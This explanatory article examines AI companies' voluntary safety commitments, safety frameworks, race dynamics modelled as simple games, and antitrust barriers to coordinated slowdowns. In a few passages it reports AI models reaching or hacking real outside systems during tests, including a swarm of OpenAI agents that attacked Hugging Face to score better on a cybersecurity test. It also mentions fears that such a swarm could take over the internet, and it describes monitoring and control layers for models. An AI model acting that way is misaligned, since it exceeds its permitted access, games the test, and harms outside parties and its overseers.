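# Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, and whether industry consensus changes how they work

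## What have AI companies promised, and what makes a promise voluntary?

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises about safety that no law requires AI companies to make. Since 2023 the largest AI companies have promised governments, customers and their own staff that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, guard the models against theft and, in some circumstances, hold a model back. Breaking most of these promises carries no legal penalty. People disagree about how much the promises change what companies do, including whether companies keep a promise more reliably when researchers and executives across rival companies share the view behind it.

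Most of the companies making these promises are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its abilities from data. Release comes later, when customers can use the model. A cautious company can stop at either stage, or it can release the model with safeguards, such as filters that block questions about growing a pathogen. The promises mostly address severe dangers, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or acting against its developer's instructions.

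Competition discourages caution. A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests is the only one set back by the delay, but everyone benefits if the tests prevent an accident. Competition in which each developer fears that caution will give a rival the lead is usually called race dynamics, and it is the obvious reason for companies to make promises together.

A promise is voluntary if the company was free to refuse it and remains free to withdraw. The company may still have been under pressure to make it. Governments brought companies together for all three of the big joint promises described below, and each time legislation was the possible alternative. Breaking a voluntary promise can also have legal consequences, because American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive the public, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Some of what was once voluntary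 is now required. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, obliges large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, though each company still writes most of its policy's content.

### Joint pledges, safety frameworks and one-off promises

A joint pledge is a voluntary commitment that several companies sign together, usually with a government. Its wording has to suit every signatory, so it tends to be short and general. Its advantage is that each company can see its rivals accept the same terms.

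A safety framework is a company's own published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Frameworks explain which abilities count as dangerous and what the company will do about them in far more detail than any joint pledge. A company can rewrite its framework when it likes, and all three have gone through several versions. Some edits only tidy the language, while others are material changes, meaning that they alter a commitment's scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence, for instance by turning "we will" into "we aim to".

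One-off promises concern a single act or resource. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement didn't say how much computing power the company had secured. Because the amount was fixed at mid-2023 levels, it would shrink as a share of the company's resources as those grew, and the company could leave most of it unused until the fourth year without breaking the promise. OpenAI made a promise that was easier to check in May 2024, when its board set up a safety committee, gave it 90 days to review the company's practices, and undertook to publish an update on the recommendations the board adopted. Anyone could check whether the update appeared, though the board kept full control over what went into it.

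### The parts of a commitment

A commitment that could constrain a company has a condition that triggers it, a required action, a standard of evidence for deciding whether the condition has been met, a person or body that decides, and usually an escape clause. The company may not spell out all of these parts. A clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has all five.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI set two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in the biological and chemical area if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training in a relevant field, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to be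 counterfactual, meaning beyond what the novice could have managed with the tools available in 2021. A model that recites a textbook page on bacteria does not qualify, but one that corrects a beginner's failed laboratory steps until the culture grows might well. A model reaches Critical in the same area if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making one, through connected equipment, without a human.

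If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI promised to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because the model may be dangerous even before release if someone steals it or an employee is careless.

The evidence comes from automated tests that staff can run often and from slower studies, such as experts probing the model by hand or trials that compare novices working with and without it. OpenAI then publishes some of the results in a system card (other companies say "model card"), a report released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. The safeguards a model gets depend heavily on whether the company must show that the model has reached a threshold or that it has not. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries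 out tasks on the web, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do what the threshold describes. A company with the same written threshold that required definitive evidence first would have released the same model with less protection.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. So the person responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position also decides whether its safety restrictions apply.

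An escape clause then lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape really has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The clause also makes OpenAI's caution depend partly on what other companies do, which is the clearest sign in any of these documents of why industry-wide agreement might matter. Anthropic addressed the same difficulty in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, by separating what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

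### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies agreed to a list of eight commitments at the Biden White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, which made sixteen. The companies committed to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws ("red-teaming"), covering misuse, harms to society, and national-security dangers such as biological weapons and hacking;
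2. work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities, and on attempts to get round safeguards, with each other and with governments;
3. invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways for users to tell when sound or images come from AI, such as watermarks;
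6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do and on appropriate uses;
7. prioritise research on the risks that AI poses to society;
8. develop frontier AI to help with large problems such as disease and climate change.

The list mixes very different kinds of commitments. An outsider can check whether a report exists, but nobody can say at what point a company has failed to "prioritise" a field of research or to "work toward" sharing information. The eighth item describes something the companies meant to do anyway. Researchers have nevertheless scored the signatories item by item.

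None of the eight involves a capability threshold, and none obliges a company to hold a model back whatever the testers find.

A sentence on scope narrowed the list further. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the signatories gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This excluded every model already on the market, including the ones that had prompted the public's worry. It also excluded any new model that was weaker overall than the best of 2023, even if it was unusually good at one dangerous thing. How much the promise covers today depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the promise now covers more models, because today's serious models all exceed GPT-4. If the frontier moves, the promise covers only whichever company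 is ahead, and a developer that releases a model slightly behind the leader's doesn't have to red-team it or report on it. The examples suggest that "current" means July 2023, but the wording is ambiguous.

The companies also said they meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and Congress has not passed such a law.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

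Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They included most of the big American signatories of 2023, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. No other major joint pledge on frontier safety has included companies from so many rival countries.

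The signatories went well beyond the 2023 list by each agreeing to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each company also agreed to explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds and, in the extreme case where it could not, to refrain from developing or deploying the model at all. They promised to publish safety frameworks covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several companies wrote their first framework because of this deadline, so the joint pledge also led to individual ones.

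But each company sets its own thresholds. The Seoul text commits them only to explaining how they chose those thresholds, and allows for advice from governments. Two signatories can therefore set quite different thresholds and both keep the promise. The commitments on outside scrutiny are even weaker. Companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks, and they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

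### The White House Accord of 2026

The newest joint pledge dates from 29 September 2026. Donald Trump published it on his Truth Social account as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it has one page of text and one of signatures. "Superintelligence" normally means AI far beyond human ability, but here it refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the same day announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence".

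*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others train on. Some accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI, because xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier pledges, did not sign this one, and neither did any company from outside the United States.

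The six agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
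- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they turn up;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The phrase about hacking was a response to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached real outside systems during tests. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

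Measured against the five parts of a commitment, the accord is strong on outside scrutiny but specifies almost nothing about what should trigger action. It has no capability threshold. It requires companies to build a system of controls and fix the problems it finds, but nothing in its four layers commits them to hold back a model they cannot make safe, which the Seoul signatories had promised to do. The accord is firmer than the Seoul text on outside scrutiny because it requires an external auditor, whereas the Seoul text qualifies outside involvement with "if at all". An auditor who sees only the finished model and some documents can find out much less than an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's.

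Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that it creates no legal duty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves because the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors, but Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC polices deceptive claims by companies, so it is the agency most likely to treat a broken public promise as an offence.

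Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, while noting that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, by contrast, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race dynamics would reduce the risks. Both views of the accord can be accurate, because it is a developing standard that leaves each company's incentives largely unchanged.

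The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, added some. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The dates make the accord much easier to check, since by February anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. The order is odd, though, because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards. Each company also writes its own standards and picks its own auditor, and there is no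 deadline for finishing an audit.

### Industry consensus and safety culture

At the White House, Huang described the developers as "moving together as one". That is a claim of industry consensus, meaning a view on safety that most researchers and leaders across competing companies hold and know the others hold. Suppose the heads of five companies each privately think that a certain kind of model needs six more months of testing, but believe the other four would release it tomorrow. This isn't a consensus because none of them knows the others agree, and each will probably act as if they didn't.

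To observe a consensus, one would want evidence that people agree and that they know they agree. An anonymous survey across rival companies could show whether people give similar answers to a specific question, such as which test result should stop a release. Asking the same people to predict their rivals' answers would show whether they know that they agree. If there were a consensus, frameworks at different companies would also converge on similar thresholds, and competitors' researchers, as well as campaigners, would criticize a company that skipped a normal precaution.

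A signed pledge is decent evidence that the signatories know of each other's stated position, but poor evidence of what they believe, since a chief executive sitting next to the president has other reasons to sign. The people in the room also disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Zuckerberg also spoke of a start. The six visibly share the view that a frontier developer should have controls and that somebody should check them, but the accord records no shared view on when to stop.

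Each company has its own safety culture, which is what it rewards, tolerates and stops in practice when safety conflicts with speed or revenue. Outsiders can read a company's safety framework, but its culture shows only in particular decisions, such as whether a launch is delayed after a bad test result, whether testers get three weeks or three days with the final model, and whether an engineer who raises an alarm is promoted or sidelined. Sociologists who study organisations use the word "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. For example, a company may have a strict framework but habitually overrule its testers, and it can look the same from outside as a careful company unless internal emails leak.

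Something close to that happened on the day of the accord. While Brockman was in Washington to sign for OpenAI, The New York Times reported, partly based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. One report about one set of warnings can't establish the culture of a whole company, but it is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what people did when a warning was inconvenient.

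## How could a shared view in the field change what a company does?

A shared view about safety could change a company's conduct if it affects something the company's executives need, but otherwise they can ignore it. Executives need staff who are hard to find, paying customers and a working relationship with governments. When nobody has a good answer to a question, they often look at what everyone else does. And before they delay a model, they want to know whether their rivals would delay too.

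### Recruitment and the threat to leave

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and several rich companies compete to hire them. Many of these people might come to think that a responsible developer lets outsiders test its models before release, and prefer to work at one that does. A company that refuses outside testing would then have to pay more to hire them, do without them, or allow the testing. Its current employees have the same leverage if they can credibly threaten to leave, and executives may change the policy before anyone resigns because they can guess who would.

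People do seem to be moving toward Anthropic, the developer that most advertises its caution. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described the flow of talent as one-sided. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that year that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported higher retention at Anthropic than at Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Amodei said many Anthropic employees were turning down $100 million offers from Meta.

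None of this shows that engineers stayed because of safety, since they could also have stayed for their shares. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion when Meta was making those offers and, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, at $380 billion by 2026. Job interviews don't establish motive either. Anthropic has always held a culture interview, but Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. The founder of one preparation company described this as spending a few thousand dollars to get a salary $200,000 higher.

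Companies can also respond to the threat of resignations without changing their behaviour. Nolan describes rivals answering Anthropic's recruiting with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements. Resignations can also backfire. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about an organisation's quality tend to leave first, though they would have complained loudest had they stayed. And because the threat to leave depends on differences between companies, it does little about a fault they all share. A researcher who thinks every frontier developer is moving too fast has no better employer in the industry to go to.

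### The "Race to the Top"

Dario Amodei bases his general theory of Anthropic's purpose partly on this channel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that the company hoped to reduce the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own. Other developers could adopt the safety techniques it published. Its responsible practices would attract the best people, which would push other companies to match those practices. Its published analyses of risk would help the public oversee the whole industry.

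Amodei gives an example from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, once a few candidates have done so, the other companies become much more interested in X. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media, and compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

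The mechanism is plausible, because when a candidate turns down a job and names a competitor's practice as the reason, the recruiter learns something more specific than any open letter could convey. But Amodei has an interest in the claim. He runs the company in question, and he also uses the Race to the Top to justify a safety-minded company building a dangerous technology at all. He doesn't name X, the rival, or anything the rival did after becoming interested. A good test would check whether rivals adopted the practices that departing candidates mentioned sooner or more often than the ones they didn't, but Amodei offers no record of this.

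The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developers, likes the candidates' part of the story but sees how it could mislead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he suggests that candidates may cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which gives the rival a false idea of how much X matters to recruits. The market in interview coaching makes this a serious concern.

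Amodei concedes a "real tension" in that the leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices but, by being ahead, also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. If the best practices on offer are still badly inadequate, as he believes, that is a poor trade, especially since Amodei also says that the method works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Amodei points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this but says that at other times it doesn't. The disagreement depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals and how much it improves their practices, and nobody has measured either.

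The practices that spread this way are probably the ones rivals can adopt easily. A rival that loses candidates because it lacks a policy document can write one in a few weeks, but if it loses them because it won't accept a two-month delay, it must either accept the delay or raise salaries, and raising salaries costs less. The Race to the Top should therefore spread documents and research more readily than restraint. Amodei's own plan for slowing down fits this prediction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators unilaterally, but leaves limits on the pace of progress to a later step that requires coordination across the industry.

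### Professional norms and imitation

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow so alike. A government or a powerful partner may force a practice on all of them. They may copy a peer that looks successful because they don't know what works. And professionals who trained together take their standards with them when they move between employers.

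Nobody has a proven method for deciding that a model is safe to release, so a company writing its first policy will naturally start from a rival's. Researchers also move between companies. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has written on cooperation between AI companies, has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Once enough researchers regard a certain test as part of competent work, people inside a company have to justify skipping it rather than running it.

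Safety frameworks are the most likely case of AI companies imitating one another. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic published the first one and that the other companies all followed within a few months. OpenAI took three months, which fits his account, but Google DeepMind took eight, and several others waited until the Seoul commitments gave them a deadline. Dubach objects that shared regulatory pressure could explain the similar frameworks without any race to the top. His explanation is plausible even for the early months, because the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its list of topics included "responsible capability scaling". Most likely, the other companies used Anthropic's framework as a template, and governments gave them a reason to do so by a certain date.

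A company that copies under uncertainty copies what it can see, and what it can see is the document.

### Policies that stay on paper

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how a document can stop matching the work it describes. Organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, investors and the public expect them, and the structures bring legitimacy whether or not they help. When a structure interferes with the work, an organisation would lose efficiency by following it strictly and legitimacy by abolishing it. It therefore keeps the structure formally in place but doesn't follow it in daily work, which is called decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying or planning it. Meyer and Rowan observed that such organisations avoid close inspection and operate on the assumption that everyone is acting in good faith.

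James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested the idea in 2001 on American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some never carried out the plans, and this was more common where top executives had more power over the board. The finding is relevant to OpenAI, whose board can reverse the chief executive's safety decisions, because that power is a check only if the board is independent enough to use it.

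A safety framework has the features that Meyer and Rowan associate with decoupling, in which an organization adopts a formal policy but doesn't follow it in practice. The company gets credit when it publishes the framework, but following it becomes hard only later, when a bad test result would delay a launch. Few outsiders can see whether the company follows it then. Shared conviction among researchers gives some protection, because the staff who run the tests would have to go along with ignoring the results.

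A shared view gives less protection against a problem that Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described in 2012, in which an organisation faithfully follows its policy without achieving the policy's purpose. A developer could run every test in its framework and miss the danger because the tests measure the wrong thing. If the whole field trusts the same tests, the mistake is harder to notice.

### Reputation with customers and governments

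When researchers generally agree on what counts as normal practice, buyers can judge a developer by a standard they couldn't set themselves. A hospital that buys access to a model can't test it for hidden dangers, but it can ask whether the developer follows that practice. The company's sales team then has a reason to support its safety team, because a missing system card or a failed audit may lose the company a contract. Governments have additional influence because they both buy models and can threaten legislation.

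Customers mostly want a capable model, however. In September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

Governments don't reliably reward caution either. In Basu's summary, the White House's terms that month were that the companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". A reputation for caution may therefore hurt a developer that wants federal contracts.

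Warnings about danger can also work as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that it is very capable. ProMarket notes that some critics regard the security precautions around Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a marketing gimmick. If they are even partly right, a company can gain from sounding worried without taking any costly precaution.

### Knowing that rivals would also slow down

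Recruitment, imitation and reputation can all reduce what a single company loses by being cautious, but the company still fears that a rival will use the delay to get ahead. High-ranking employees of several leading developers acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in their Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that experts think no company can credibly slow down on its own.

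A small game shows when a shared view could remove the fear. Two AI developers, or labs, each decide whether to wait while they improve their safeguards or to race ahead. The numbers are invented and represent everything a lab cares about, including money, influence and not causing a disaster.

| Payoff to a lab that… | if the other lab waits | if the other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| waits | 10 | 0 |
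| races | 8 | 4 |

Suppose one lab thinks the other will wait with probability *p*. The expected value of waiting is then 10*p*, and the expected value of racing is 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p*. Waiting is at least as good as racing if 10*p* ≥ 4 + 4*p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

A lab that sees a 0.5 probability that its rival will wait expects a payoff of 6 from racing and 5 from waiting. It will race, even though it would much prefer that both waited, and its rival reasons in the same way. If a credible joint statement raises each lab's estimate to 0.7, waiting is worth 7 and racing 6.8, so both labs wait. The statement changes what each lab expects the other to do without changing the payoffs. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, or stag hunt.

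The statement should be public, because each lab's choice depends on what it thinks the other expects. If lab B privately promises lab A that it will wait, A learns something about B's intentions. But B will wait only if it trusts A to wait too, and A may not know whether B trusts it.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 8 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 4 + 8*p*, which exceeds 10*p* at every probability. Even a lab that is certain the other will wait gets 12 by racing and only 10 by waiting. Both labs still prefer 10 each to 4 each, so both could sincerely sign a statement in favour of waiting, but both would then race.

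Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed competition between AI companies as a collective action problem and identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. All five appear in the game: trust that others will cooperate (*p*), a large shared gain from cooperating (the 10), a small loss from cooperating alone (the 0), a small advantage from defecting alone (the 8 or 12), and a heavy loss if everybody defects (the 4).

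Changing one payoff can encourage waiting as much as a large increase in trust. If customers and recruits rewarded a careful lab enough to raise the lone waiter's payoff from 0 to 2, waiting in the original game would be worthwhile at a 1/2 probability that the rival also waits, instead of 2/3. More competitors make waiting harder to justify. Five frontier developers signed the White House accord, not counting the chipmaker Nvidia. If one racer is enough to remove the benefit of waiting, and rivals decide independently, each of a lab's four rivals must be about 90% likely to wait for the chance that all four wait to reach 2/3.

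Even in the friendlier version of the game, a statement may not be credible. A lab that intends to race would sign too, because it gets 8 instead of 4 if the other lab waits. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate is weak evidence if someone planning to defect would make the same promise. Gary Charness tested this in experiments published in 2000, but found that people reached the better outcome far more often when they could send a message before acting. That is encouraging, although his subjects were playing for small sums.

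Labs also face each other more than once. Suppose that in the version with 12, both labs wait until one of them races, and then both race in every later round. The lab that races first gains 2 once and loses 6 in each later round. Waiting is better for it if it values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. Repetition can therefore sustain cooperation where a statement can't, but only if labs quickly notice when one starts racing, and only if no lab can win the whole contest in one round.

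### When the winner takes everything

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that kind of decisive contest in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system is safe. If it isn't, disaster strikes everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

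When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level in equilibrium equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. A team that leads by 0.3 under total enmity chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With half the enmity, it chooses 0.6, which lowers the chance to 40%. The leader can take more care because the team behind now does as well by letting a fairly careful rival win as by cutting corners to overtake it.

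Industry consensus could plausibly lower enmity between labs. If researchers at one lab believe that another lab's standards are sound, losing to it is less frightening. But in the model, the danger surprisingly rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is a close second has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Labs may therefore reduce the risk by telling each other how they intend to behave, but increase it by revealing how close they are to a breakthrough.

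### Which game are AI companies playing?

Leaders of AI companies mostly talk as if they were in the assurance game. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes. But by Aumann's argument, executives in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say such things, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in one.

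Past inaction doesn't show whether AI labs are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Nicholas Felstead, an antitrust researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause and no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Labs in an assurance game that trusted each other too little would behave the same way as labs in a prisoner's dilemma.

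Recent technical progress probably increases the reward for racing while other companies hold back. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. If so, a lead of a few months grows over time. Felstead adds that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so see its own victory as good for safety.

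The same acceleration makes racing more dangerous for the racer. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. A lab racing alone could cause such an accident as easily as two racing each other. An executive who takes this seriously should lower their estimate of every payoff from racing, including the 12. A shared view can therefore change which game the labs are in if it is about the size of the danger, but not if it merely favours cooperation.

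The assurance game seems to fairly describe modest steps that others can check, such as an extra round of testing or a delay of a few weeks, because a lab gains little by being the only one to skip them. A pause of many months, just as AI begins to improve itself, looks more like the version with 12, particularly if some developers stay outside the agreement. This is why Anthropic's offer depends on verification. The company has also warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

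### Does competition law limit agreements to slow down?

Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need an agreement with monitoring and penalties, the kind that American competition law treats most harshly. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) described the tension between protecting competition and cooperating on AI five years before the companies began publicly discussing a joint slowdown.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause takes much the same form, since rivals would promise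 one another not to build or sell new models. A court that saw it that way would not consider whether the pause was wise.

The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting set safety thresholds. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each lab instead signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact, though one lab's failed test still reduces another lab's output. A formal pact between the labs carries the most legal risk. A plaintiff would use the features that make the pact work (commitment,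 notification, verification and penalties) to prove that an agreement existed.

Safety may not count as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more open to a safety argument about AI, because the harms could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. A company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

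The subscribers' lawsuit shows that public agreement between company leaders can be enough to prompt a legal claim. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs sued six days later, alleging that the exchange was part of an illegal deal. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they trace the alleged coordination back to the July statement by employees. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from signing a contract, and the claim may well fail. But labs would come to expect restraint from each other through public declarations like these, which now bring legal costs.

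Amodei asked the government to mediate the companies' safety talks or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for them. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting the talks. Tacit approval from officials would not be enough to protect the companies, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that such approval gave the oil companies no antitrust immunity.

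The uncertainty also affects milder forms of cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information to detect outsiders who copy their models by harvesting the outputs, but the International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that they were unsure how much they could lawfully share. There is little official guidance. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the very end of its term. The two agencies only began asking for views on new guidance in February 2026.

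That July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a partial remedy, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would give developers a defence in court if they had collaborated in good faith and only to address an AI-security risk that the bill covers. A summary by PolicyRisk says that the protected collaboration could include "limited delays or restrictions" if the companies notified the Justice Department in writing, and that courts could stop conduct that harmed competition. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill of this kind because they think legal doubt deters legitimate work. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

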